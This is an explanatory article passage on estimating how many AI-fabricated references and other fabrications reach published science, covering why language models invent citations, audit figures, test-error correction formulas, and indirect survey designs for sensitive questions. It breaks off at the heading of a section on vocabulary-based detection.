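# Estimating how much AI-fabricated content enters the scientific record and later training data

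## What is being counted, and how imperfect tests mislead

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and since late 2022 researchers have used them to search the literature, draft and translate manuscripts, and format bibliographies. The models also fabricate references, and sometimes authors, data or entire articles, in correct scholarly form. Some of these fabrications pass peer review into journals, and from there enter the text on which developers train later models. Most cases go unnoticed, so nobody has a list of them. Anyone who wants to know how common they are has to estimate a *hidden prevalence*, the true share of cases in a population where most cases stay concealed or unseen.

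One of the cases that did come to light began early in 2026, when Google Scholar automatically alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on spotting fabricated papers, that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that he did not recognise the reference attributed to him. The article, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), tests whether ChatGPT can estimate a dental practice's carbon footprint. Its eleventh reference lists Cabanac and his two real co-authors, the year 2021, the title "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" and the journal *Nature*.

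*Nature* never published such an article. There is only a 2021 preprint, which IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, lists under a longer title that continues "Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals". According to the listing, *Nature* ran a feature on the preprint that year, which may explain why the reference named the journal. The DOI in the reference (the permanent identifier that publishers and preprint servers assign to a work) did not lead to the preprint either. The reference was used to support a claim about the biases of ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2021, and it appeared one paragraph after the authors had warned that ChatGPT fabricates sources.

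Cabanac reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the authors, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped to find candidate references and that the authors had reviewed and verified them all. He said this one was "a corrupted citation" that slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. Cabanac noticed it because the alert was about his own work and he happens to specialize in fabricated papers, but most false references don't reach such a reader.

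### How a model produces a false reference

Language models are first trained to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. With enough text, a model learns regular patterns such as the form of a reference, which starts with surnames, followed by a year, title, journal, volume and page range. Those patterns don't determine whether a particular paper exists. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) classes references as arbitrary facts, because no rule settles whether a reference absent from the training text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to pet photographs, from which an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but can't work out a pet's birthday, however advanced it is.

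Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, after the first stage of training, a model should get arbitrary facts of some type wrong at least as often as the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no mistakes. Because many scientific papers attract few citations, many bibliographic records appear little more than once. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible for his field but incorrect.

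A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know". Later stages of training aim to reduce errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the field's main tests work against this. A test rewards guessing if it gives a point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and no penalty for a wrong answer. Whether models produce false citations also depends on what the prompt requests. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. False citations appeared when the prompt asked for sources.

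The form of a model's guess depends on how often the real record appeared in its training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique. The model cited a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi and three others. Some of the author names come from one real study, the opening of the title comes from another, and the journal is real. The rest of the title and the numbers have no identifiable source. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

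Niimi then had the model generate 100 computer science references and checked each by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and the other 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong. Accuracy rose with the real paper's citation count, which is a rough proxy for how often its record appears in the training text. At around 90 citations the output began to shift from synthesis to recall, and above about 1,200 it was nearly verbatim. These thresholds are loose because they come from one model and 100 records. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journal names, which needed about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. The model can mix up even very famous papers when their records are similar. One output combined the author names from the original paper on generative adversarial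 networks, an image-generation method, with a title that borrowed phrasing from later surveys.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 108,000 references from nine models. Author names were wrong far more often than the other fields, which fits Niimi's result if most of those errors are in the co-authors' names. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that. They could also use one model's internal activations to predict fairly well whether a given field was false, so the activations contain information about the error that isn't visible in the printed reference.

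The models in these experiments had no access to search, but search does not eliminate the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full record. About half of the entries were correct in every field, and entries for recent papers were much less accurate than those for popular ones. Some errors replaced the whole entry, with author, title and venue wrong together, while others affected a single field. The dental reference, with its correct authors and wrong journal, is closer to the second kind.

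### Machine-written, false, fraudulent

*AI-assisted text* is text that a language model wrote, edited or translated, whether or not any of it is false. *AI-fabricated content* is a reference, author, datum, image or whole paper that a model invented and that someone presents as real. Either can occur without the other. A chemist who has a model translate an accurate manuscript has produced AI-assisted text but no fabrication. A historian who writes every sentence herself but pastes in one invented reference from a chatbot has published a fabrication, and a style detector should find nothing in her prose. An estimate of how much text is AI-assisted therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much content is fabricated.

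The easiest fabrication to count is the *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist. Even here, scoring methods can disagree, as the dental reference shows. Niimi's scoring relies mainly on the title and would class it as a real paper with wrong details. Naser's automated check awards up to 60 points for overlap between title words, 20 for authors and 20 for the year. It treats 80 or more as a confirmed match and 65 to 79 as a probable one. If the database holds the preprint's full title, the dental reference shares 9 of its 16 words, matches on authors and year, and scores about 74. That counts as a real reference under the lenient threshold of 65, but as a hallucination under the strict threshold of 80, which Naser uses for the main results.

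An *unmatched reference* is a citation that a checking procedure could not find in its indexes. It may be fabricated, but it may also be misprinted or unindexed. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of chatbots' orthodontic advice, distinguishes references that a search found, references that a completed search did not find, and references for which the search could not be completed. According to the audit, studies conventionally count every unverified reference as hallucinated.

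None of these definitions depends on intent. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, points out in Naddaf and Quill's article that misspelled names, wrong years and bad DOIs were common long before generative AI. An author in a hurry may ask a chatbot only to format a reference list and get back altered titles, while a paper mill, a business that sells authorship slots, may generate the entire article. The resulting entries can look identical, and the largest audit so far could not determine the cause of what it found, according to the report in Practical Neurology. Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik would call non-existent references misconduct where they serve as data that directly support the findings, as in a review or a bibliometric study. That judgement is about particular papers and their authors, whereas a prevalence estimate measures how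 much content is false, and other evidence is needed to work out how much of it is fraud.

### The unit of counting

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were fabricated, and that they appeared in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers. That is one reference in 24,000, 1.6 fabricated references per thousand papers, or one paper in roughly 890 with at least one fabricated reference. The first and last rates are both correct but differ by a factor of 27, because one is per reference and the other is per paper.

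The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference also depends on how long their reference lists are. If each reference independently has a chance q of being fabricated, a paper with n references has at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At one fabrication per thousand references, a short report with 10 references has a 1% chance and a review with 100 has a chance of about 9.5%. A journal of reviews would then have about nine times the share of affected papers as a journal of short reports, even though the fabrication rate per reference is the same. In practice fabrications cluster, because an author who pastes in one is likely to paste in several, so the same number of false references affects a smaller share of papers.

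The trend also depends on the unit counted. In the *Lancet* audit, fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate per paper, which rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The definition of an error can matter even more. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, 7% of the references were fabricated, half had no errors, and only 8% of the answers had every citation fully right.

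Any signal would appear at some rate even without language models. Analysts estimate that rate with the *baseline*, which is the signal's rate before the models came into wide use. The *excess* is the observed rate minus the baseline. If 2023 served as the baseline for the *Lancet* figures, the excess in early 2026 would be 0.361% minus 0.035%, or about 0.33% of papers. But ChatGPT was already in use in 2023, so that baseline probably includes some machine-made cases and makes the excess slightly too low. The excess could also be too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as how quickly indexes list new work.

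### Correcting an observed rate for test error

Every estimation method relies on a test, such as a survey question, a detector or a database lookup, that flags some items and not others. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity.

The standard correction goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let t be the true rate. Flags come from two places, the true cases that the test catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

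observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags the test would raise if there were no true cases. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to account for the cases the test missed.

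The two error rates usually come from a hand-labelled sample, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of points from different peer reviewers were similar. Against 164 hand-labelled pairs, it flagged 61 of the 70 similar ones (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and left 91 of the 94 others unflagged (a specificity of 96.8%). If this test flagged 10% of a large collection, the corrected rate would be (0.10 − 0.032) / 0.839, or about 8.1%. The raw figure would be too high because false alarms would outnumber misses.

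An insensitive test misses true cases, so its observed rate has to be corrected upward, and the correction can be very large. If a test catches a fifth of true cases and raises no false alarms, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions, includes a batch in which the checker flagged nothing although faults were present. Reweighting zero flags cannot recover the true rate, and a near-zero rate from such a test gives almost no information about how many cases there are.

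*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. A test that flags half of the true cases and 40% of the non-cases has a denominator of 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. When the denominator is zero, the test flags cases and non-cases at the same rate and provides no information.

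All this assumes that the error rates from the hand-labelled sample hold in the whole population. For references, I expect this to be the assumption most likely to fail, because a lookup that works well for English-language journals will raise more false alarms on books or regional journals. Applying a single specificity to a mixed collection can then correct one part too little and another too much.

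### When the thing counted is rare

False alarms do the most damage when true cases are scarce, because nearly every item checked could produce one. A lookup with a specificity of 99.99%, applied to the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit, would produce about 9,700 false flags, more than twice the 4,046 fabrications the audit reported. If all 4,046 were indeed fabricated and the lookup caught every one, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. To keep false flags down to a tenth of the true ones, the lookup could raise only about one false alarm per 240,000 genuine references.

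*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through the same problem for content moderation. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high, and about half of the flags are false.

The formula would correct for this if the specificity were known exactly, but measuring a specificity so close to 100% takes an enormous sample. Suppose a team runs its lookup on 10,000 references known to be genuine and gets no false alarms. By the usual rule of thumb, the team can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.03%. Over 97.1 million references, a rate that low could still produce up to about 29,000 false flags.

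The practical solution is to check the flags and calculate what share of them is correct, which is called precision. Naser had a second model with web search re-examine 75 references that the pipeline had classed as hallucinated, and 8 turned out to be real. The *Lancet* audit also estimated its precision but not its sensitivity, so the number of fabrications it missed is unknown.

When the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula's numerator is negative, and so is the estimate. With the peer-review classifier above, an observed 2% gives a "true rate" of about −1.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, which is reasonable as bookkeeping, but a zero produced this way is poor evidence that there are no cases. A negative estimate can come from chance in a small sample, or from a test that raises fewer false alarms in the field than it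 did on the labelled sample.

The imagined lookup has this problem. The audit's observed rate was 0.004% of references, well under 0.01%, so the formula would return a negative number. Even if all 4,046 flags had been wrong, the audit's false-alarm rate would have been only 0.004%. The example therefore cannot describe the finished audit, which used an AI step to separate fabrications from formatting discrepancies. But it does show why a lookup without such a second step would be useless at this scale.

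### Behaviour, style and falsehood

The correction applies only to what the test detects and cannot convert it into a different quantity. Surveys and disclosure statements measure what authors report having done with a language model, and they are less sensitive when people prefer not to admit it. A candid answer from the dental authors would have shown that they used ChatGPT to look for references, but not whether one of those references was false.

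Vocabulary counts and automated detectors identify AI-assisted text by its style. Vocabulary counts track *marker words*, which belong to no particular research subject and whose use rose sharply after language models spread. Automated detectors use statistical patterns in the prose. Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag the chemist's accurate translation and miss the historian's invented reference.

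Only methods that check a paper against outside evidence can detect falsehood itself. This can mean looking up its references in indexes or having people check an *audit sample*, a random selection of items, one by one. A lookup could have caught the dental reference, depending on its threshold. Each method finds only the kind of falsehood it is designed to detect, so a paper with invented data and a flawless bibliography passes a reference check. These methods also cannot show directly whether a person or a machine made the error, so they too need a baseline.

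## Asking authors: disclosures, surveys and indirect questioning

The simplest way to find out how authors use language models is to ask them, and many journals now do so on their submission forms. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* covers 49 journals from the medical publisher BMJ Group, where the question is compulsory. Between April and November 2024, these journals received 25,114 research manuscripts, and authors declared some use of AI for 1,431 of them (5.7%). Most of those who declared it (87%) had used it to improve their writing. Far fewer reported the tasks most likely to introduce fabrications: 87 had generated data or other output, 49 had searched the literature and 14 had managed references.

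He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked instead for declarations in the published papers themselves. They searched the text of 75,172 papers published in leading journals since 2023 for terms such as "ChatGPT", and had a language model judge whether each matching passage declared AI help with writing. Only 76 papers, about one in a thousand, declared such help. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, which is still only a thirteenth of the BMJ rate.

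The two counts cover different things. Authors can answer "yes" on a BMJ form without mentioning it in the article, and a few journals collect declarations only in the submission system or the cover letter, where He and Bu could not see them. He and Bu also left out uses other than writing, and many papers from early 2023 must have been submitted before ChatGPT existed. A "disclosure rate" therefore means little unless readers know where authors made the declaration and what it had to cover.

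### Why declared use falls so far below admitted use

Both rates are far below those in earlier surveys cited in the BMJ study, in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they had used AI in their research.

Part of this gap arises because the surveys count researchers who have used AI at all, while a declaration concerns one manuscript. Suppose 60% of researchers have used AI, each on one manuscript in five. Then 12% of manuscripts involved AI, and a declaration rate of 5.7% would mean that authors declared it in nearly half of those manuscripts. The surveys may also count uses, such as brainstorming, that authors would not think to report to a journal.

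He and Bu found that 3,556 of the 5,114 journals they examined required disclosure of AI use in January 2025, but they note that it is often unclear how much use calls for a formal statement. An author who had a chatbot smooth two paragraphs may honestly believe that this needs no more disclosure than using a spell-checker.

Embarrassment can also keep people from disclosing their use of language models. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked 180 users whether they had ever hidden their use, and 112 said they had. They then compared intentions across tasks in an experiment with 300 users. For an ordinary information search, 16% intended to conceal their use even if someone asked them directly. For five other tasks, including academic writing, the figure was 54%. The difference came mainly from how people expected others to judge them, and demographic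 background and personality had no significant effect. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than authors' conduct, but it suggests that a direct question will miss many users even when an answer is compulsory.

Declarations are also a poor guide to who uses AI. In the BMJ data, authors from Europe and South America declared AI use significantly more often than authors from Asia. Yet He and Bu's vocabulary-based estimates of AI use rose fastest in non-English-speaking countries, especially China. By those estimates, roughly 40 papers in early 2025 showed signs of AI for every one that declared it, though this ratio depends on the accuracy of the vocabulary method.

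### Randomized response

Anonymity helps only if respondents believe in it. *Indirect questioning* avoids this problem because no single answer shows what the respondent did, but researchers can still estimate the rate from the whole group's answers.

Stanley Warner introduced the idea in 1965 under the name *randomized response*. Each respondent privately uses a spinner or a pack of cards, which points with a known probability p to the statement "I have done this" and otherwise to "I have not done this". She reports only whether the statement she got is true of her. If t is the true rate, then

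share answering "true" = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (share answering "true" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to p. Researchers normally have to estimate a test's error rates, but here they set the rates themselves, so they know them exactly, provided that everyone follows the instructions. With p at 0.75, if 30% of people answer "true", the estimate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 10%. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects respondents better but shrinks the denominator, and at exactly 0.5 the answers carry no information.

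In the widely used forced-answer version, the device tells some people to answer the sensitive question truthfully, some to say "yes" regardless and the rest to say "no" regardless. The estimate becomes

t = (share answering "yes" − forced "yes") / (1 − forced "yes" − forced "no")

Jann (2011), in *Plagiarism in student papers and cheating on exams*, illustrates this with a design in which a quarter of respondents must say "yes", a quarter must say "no" and half answer truthfully. If 30% say "yes", the estimate is again 10%, because this design is mathematically the same as Warner's with p at 0.75. It feels different to respondents, however, because an innocent person may have to say "yes" to a question about fraud, and some people refuse to do so.

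Such refusals lower the estimate sharply. Someone who says "no" whatever the device shows enters the average as (0 − 0.25) / 0.5, or −50%. If the true rate is 5% and a tenth of respondents behave this way, the estimate falls to −0.5%. Something like this probably happened in an online survey of students in Bern and Zurich that Jann presents. When asked directly, 3.4% admitted to taking drugs to do better in an exam. Randomized response, which is meant to bring out more admissions, gave a significantly lower rate of 0.6%.

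Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, discuss why randomized response tends to fail online. No interviewer is there to explain the procedure, and people who do not understand it have no reason to trust it. They have to leave the computer to get a real coin or die, while the survey's operators could track a virtual die.

### The crosswise model

The *crosswise model*, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, needs no randomizing device. Respondents get two questions at once, the sensitive one and a harmless one whose rate of "yes" answers the researcher already knows, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They say only whether their two answers are the same or different, and neither response is obviously the safe one.

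If p is now the probability of a "yes" to the harmless question, "same" answers come from people with two yeses and people with two noes:

share answering "same" = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

t = (share answering "same" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

The algebra is Warner's. It requires that the two questions be unrelated, that p differ from 0.5, and that people compare their answers correctly.

Jann had an audience practise this in 2011, at a London meeting of users of the statistics program Stata. The sensitive question was whether they had ever falsified data or results, and the harmless one was about the mother's birthday, so p was 2/12. They were to write A for "same" or B for "different". Twenty-four people wrote A, ten wrote B and one wrote C. Leaving out the C,

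t = (24/34 + 2/12 − 1) / (2 × 2/12 − 1) = −0.127 / −0.667 = 19.1%

If nobody had falsified anything, about 28.3 of the 34 should have answered "same", because their mothers' birthdays fell in the other ten months. The actual count was 4.3 lower. Each falsifier lowers the expected number of "same" answers by two thirds, so the shortfall corresponds to 6.5 falsifiers, or 19.1% of the 34.

The standard error is the usual one for a proportion, divided by the size of the denominator:

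√(0.706 × 0.294 / 33) / 0.667 = 11.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.1% to 43.3%, so the answers are compatible with anywhere from zero to nearly fifteen falsifiers among the respondents. If one respondent had mixed up A and B, the estimate would have moved by more than four percentage points.

Confused respondents bias the estimate in the opposite direction from the forced-answer design. Choosing A or B at random pulls the estimate towards 50%, so when the behaviour is rare, a modest number of confused respondents can raise it well above the true rate.

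### The list experiment

A *list experiment* replaces the probabilities with a comparison of two random groups. The control group sees several harmless statements and each person reports how many of them are true, without saying which. The treatment group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. The estimate is the difference between the two averages:

t = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

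If the longer list averages 2.1 and the shorter one 1.9, about 20% of people must have counted the extra, sensitive statement. This holds only if the lists are assigned at random, people count truthfully, and the sensitive statement does not change how they treat the harmless ones. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom every statement applies, because the maximum count reveals their answer. Researchers therefore mix harmless statements that most people accept with others that most reject.

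The list experiment's instructions are easier than those for a spinner or a pair of questions, but the harmless statements add a lot of noise. The table below compares the designs for 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 5%, assuming everyone answers honestly and follows the instructions. The list experiment figures are based on two groups of 500, with an assumed standard deviation of one statement in each group's counts.

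| Design | Standard error, in percentage points | Respondents needed to match 1,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| Crosswise model, p = 2/12 | 1.9 | 7,600 |
| Forced answer, a quarter "yes" and a quarter "no" | 2.8 | 17,000 |
| List experiment | 6.3 | 84,000 |

Samples as large as the last figure are rare but exist. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, reports that Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov and colleagues got responses from more than 95,000 students in a survey of AI use.

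A direct question gives a precise estimate of how many people admit to a behaviour, which may differ from how many engage in it. When the behaviour is rare, though, precision can matter more than the bias from false denials. If 5% of respondents have done it and half of them deny it, direct questioning gives an estimate of 2.5%. That error of 2.5 percentage points is smaller than the typical chance error in a list experiment with 1,000 people.

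### Surveys about fabricated data

Surveys have asked scientists directly about misconduct for decades. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled seven surveys and found that 1.97% of respondents admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. Surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification" got fewer admissions than those that used milder terms such as "alteration". When asked about colleagues, 14.12% of respondents said they knew of one who had falsified data. This figure is not a better estimate of how many scientists falsify data, because dozens of people in a department can know of the same case.

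The largest use of indirect questioning close to this subject is a Dutch survey, reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) invited researchers at all the universities and university medical centres in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. The survey used randomized response only for its two questions on fabrication and falsification in the previous three years. The estimates were 4.3% for making up data or results (95% interval 2.9% to 5.7%) and 4.2% for manipulating them. The interval around 4.3% would have been about a third as wide if the same number of people had answered a direct question.

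The Dutch figure for fabrication is twice Fanelli's, even though his also counts falsified and modified data. The technique may explain the difference, but everyone in the Dutch survey got the same version of the two questions, so there is no group that answered directly to compare with. Attitudes, definitions and the mix of people who respond may also have changed. The response rate was 21.2% at the eight institutions that supported the survey, the only ones for which the researchers could calculate it. If people with something to hide were less willing to take part, randomization could not correct for their absence.

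The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a useful rough baseline for deliberate fabrication by people. However, it estimates the share of researchers who fabricated data, not the share of papers containing fabricated data. Someone who invented one dataset and published ten honest papers in the three years counts the same as someone who invented everything. The estimates by field are too imprecise to show where a later increase might begin. For the arts and humanities, for example, the estimate is 0.7%, with an interval from 0% to 5.1%.

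### Surveys about cheating with AI

Most indirect surveys about language models have studied students. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. A control group of 457 saw four harmless statements, such as one about planning to take summer courses. A treatment group of 467 also saw a statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. Students reported only how many statements applied to them. The averages were 1.821 in the control group and 2.058 in the treatment group, and the difference gives an estimated cheating rate of 23.7%, with a standard error of 6.8 points. When Nguyen and Goto then asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted cheating this way.

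The indirect estimate is almost three times the direct one, but the 14-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so its 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 28 points. When the researchers gave a third group a statement about intending to cheat in future, the gap disappeared, with a rate of 21.6% from the list and 22.5% from direct questioning. Students apparently did not mind admitting a plan to cheat but were more reluctant to admit past cheating, which their university could punish.

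Results for subgroups are much less reliable. Nguyen and Goto report a rate of about 33% for women in their later years of study, 43 points higher than for women who had recently enrolled. That implies a rate of around −10% for the newer students. The paper reasonably describes this as no proof of cheating among them, but a true rate can't be negative, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, repeated the design from Swansea University with British undergraduates recruited in August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The control group had 616 students and the treatment group had 640, and the list had six harmless statements. The list method put the cheating rate over the previous year at 21.9% (standard error 6.5 points). When asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated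 (standard error about 1 point). These figures are very close to the Vietnamese ones, and the agreement between two such different groups is better evidence of under-reporting than either result alone.

Some of the gap between Newton's direct and indirect figures may come from the answer options. His direct question let students say they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% chose this. The list question had no such option. If most of these students counted its statement as true, the direct and indirect figures are close, at 18.3% and 21.9%, which would leave little concealment to explain.

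His participants disagreed about what "cheating" meant. One had ChatGPT turn research notes into first drafts, then edited them, and called this cheating, while another had it write essay plans and did not call that cheating. Any survey that asks researchers about "misuse" or "undisclosed use" will have the same problem.

The pilot also showed that people easily misread list questions. As an attention check, Newton showed students six statements, of which only the fifth could be true, and asked how many were true. Many answered "5", giving the statement's position instead of the count. He reworded the instructions for the main survey, but in a study without such a check, answers with the same mistake would have gone into the averages.

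Surveys can also ask people about others. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago surveyed 338 students about their own and their peers' use of AI. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% believed the average student on campus did. The researchers suspect students under-report their own use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, respondents associated admitting to AI use with being lazy or unable to do the work alone.

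Their second explanation is that students overestimate their peers' AI use because they see ChatGPT open on so many laptops, just as students are known to overestimate each other's drinking. Also, as The Hechinger Report describes the question, the 90% is the share of students who believe that the typical student uses AI, which is compatible with a wide range of actual rates of use. If 60% of students use AI, for example, then the typical student uses it, and everybody could truthfully say so.

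### Testing the methods on known cheats

Most evidence for indirect questioning comes from comparing it with direct questioning, and researchers take a technique to be more accurate if it yields more admissions. Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, reviewed 121 experiments on ways of reducing bias from dishonest answers, from studies published between 2017 and 2021. Seven of the ten papers on the crosswise model and related designs reported a significant reduction. But Zaal and colleagues warn that a higher estimate may not be more accurate, because confusion can also raise it. Researchers can tell the difference only if they know what each respondent actually did.

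Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a chance to cheat for a $2 bonus. In one game, participants privately predicted the roll of a virtual die, rolled it and reported whether they had been right. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could estimate how many people lied from how far the share of claimed wins exceeded the expected one in six. In the other game, participants had to roll a six, and the software recorded each roll, so the researchers could identify every cheat. About 25% cheated in the prediction game and about 5% in the recorded one.

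Höglinger and Jann then asked people whether they had reported their result honestly. They randomly assigned each person to a direct question, a forced-answer design, the crosswise model or an "unrelated-question" design, in which some respondents answer a harmless question instead of the sensitive one.

For the prediction game, the direct question and both designs with a randomizing step produced estimates under 5%, far below the true 25%. The crosswise model came closest, at about 15%, and would have seemed the best method if only this game had been tested. But in the recorded game, the direct and unrelated-question estimates were about right, at 5%, while the crosswise estimate was 8 percentage points too high.

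The individual data explain both results. Among people who had cheated in the prediction game, only 10% admitted it when asked directly, while the crosswise model's estimate was 28%. But the model also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Because honest players were three quarters of the group, they contributed about 8 of the estimate's 15 percentage points, and the real cheats only 7. The crosswise model therefore came closest to the true rate largely because of false positives. In the recorded game, its false-positive rate was 11.9%, and honest players contributed about 11 of the roughly 13 points.

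The other two indirect designs had no serious problem with false positives, but they did not produce significantly more confessions than direct questioning. In the recorded game, 70% of cheats confessed when asked directly, more than under any indirect design, though the differences were at most marginally significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that protecting respondents may have backfired in that game. Someone who knows that a lie could be discovered may tell the truth when asked directly, but a randomized answer lets that person lie safely.

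The similarity of the two false-positive rates suggests that a fixed group of people could not or would not follow the crosswise instructions. If they all answered at random, they made up between a fifth and a quarter of the sample. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion rather than carelessness, because honest people did not accuse themselves when asked directly.

This casts doubt on earlier successes of the method, including Jann's own. In the Swiss student survey, crosswise estimates for five kinds of misconduct were between 1.5 and 9.7 points higher than direct answers. Jann concluded in 2011 that the method clearly outperformed direct questioning, assuming that more admissions meant better data. By 2016 he and his colleagues were warning that false positives might explain the higher estimates. At the rates measured two years later, false positives alone could have produced gaps of that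 size.

The experiment concerned small sums of money and an online workforce in 2013, and researchers answering questions about their work may read instructions more carefully. But Höglinger and Jann point out that a survey on organ donation with a different design and sample found the same problem. False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of authors had knowingly published an invented reference, a crosswise survey with a false-positive rate of 11% would produce an estimate of about 12%.

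A survey could correct for false positives by including a second crosswise item about something that nobody in the sample can have done. The rate estimated for that item measures the false positives, which the Rogan-Gladen formula can then remove from the main estimate. This works only if both items confuse people equally. For randomized response, statisticians can estimate the share of respondents who ignore the device and always say "no", but Jann notes that the corrected estimates have low efficiency, so they need still larger samples.

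In Höglinger and Jann's validation tests, the designs with a randomizing step erred mostly by missing cheats. If the same was true of the Dutch survey, its 4.3% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The student list experiments have had no comparable test against individual records, so their results could be close to each other because they reflect a true rate or because they share an error.

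### What authors cannot report

All these designs protect people who know the truth and would prefer not to tell it, but they can't detect a fabrication that the author never noticed. Duane and his co-authors thought they had checked every reference in their dental article, so they could honestly have answered "no" to a question about fabricated ones, even in a survey that used a spinner or a list.

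Suppose that a share t of authors have published a fabricated reference and that a share k of those authors know it. If everyone responds and nobody lies, a survey gives k × t. If 2% of authors are affected and one in ten of them knows, the result is 0.2%. The correction formulas cannot recover the missing 1.8 percentage points, because k cannot be estimated from the answers.

Those who do know may also be hard to reach. A survey of university staff will include some customers of paper mills but is unlikely to include the people who run them. Even if a mill's owner answered, a business that produces hundreds of articles would count as one respondent.

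Surveys are better suited to conduct that authors remember, such as using a model without declaring it or citing works they never opened. Asking about unopened works is especially useful here, because a chatbot's invented reference gets into a manuscript unnoticed when the author doesn't try to open it. An indirect survey could estimate how many authors cite works without opening them, but not how many false references result, since this also depends on which model they used, what they asked it for and whether an editor or reviewer caught the error.

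## Estimating AI-assisted writing from vocabulary and detectors

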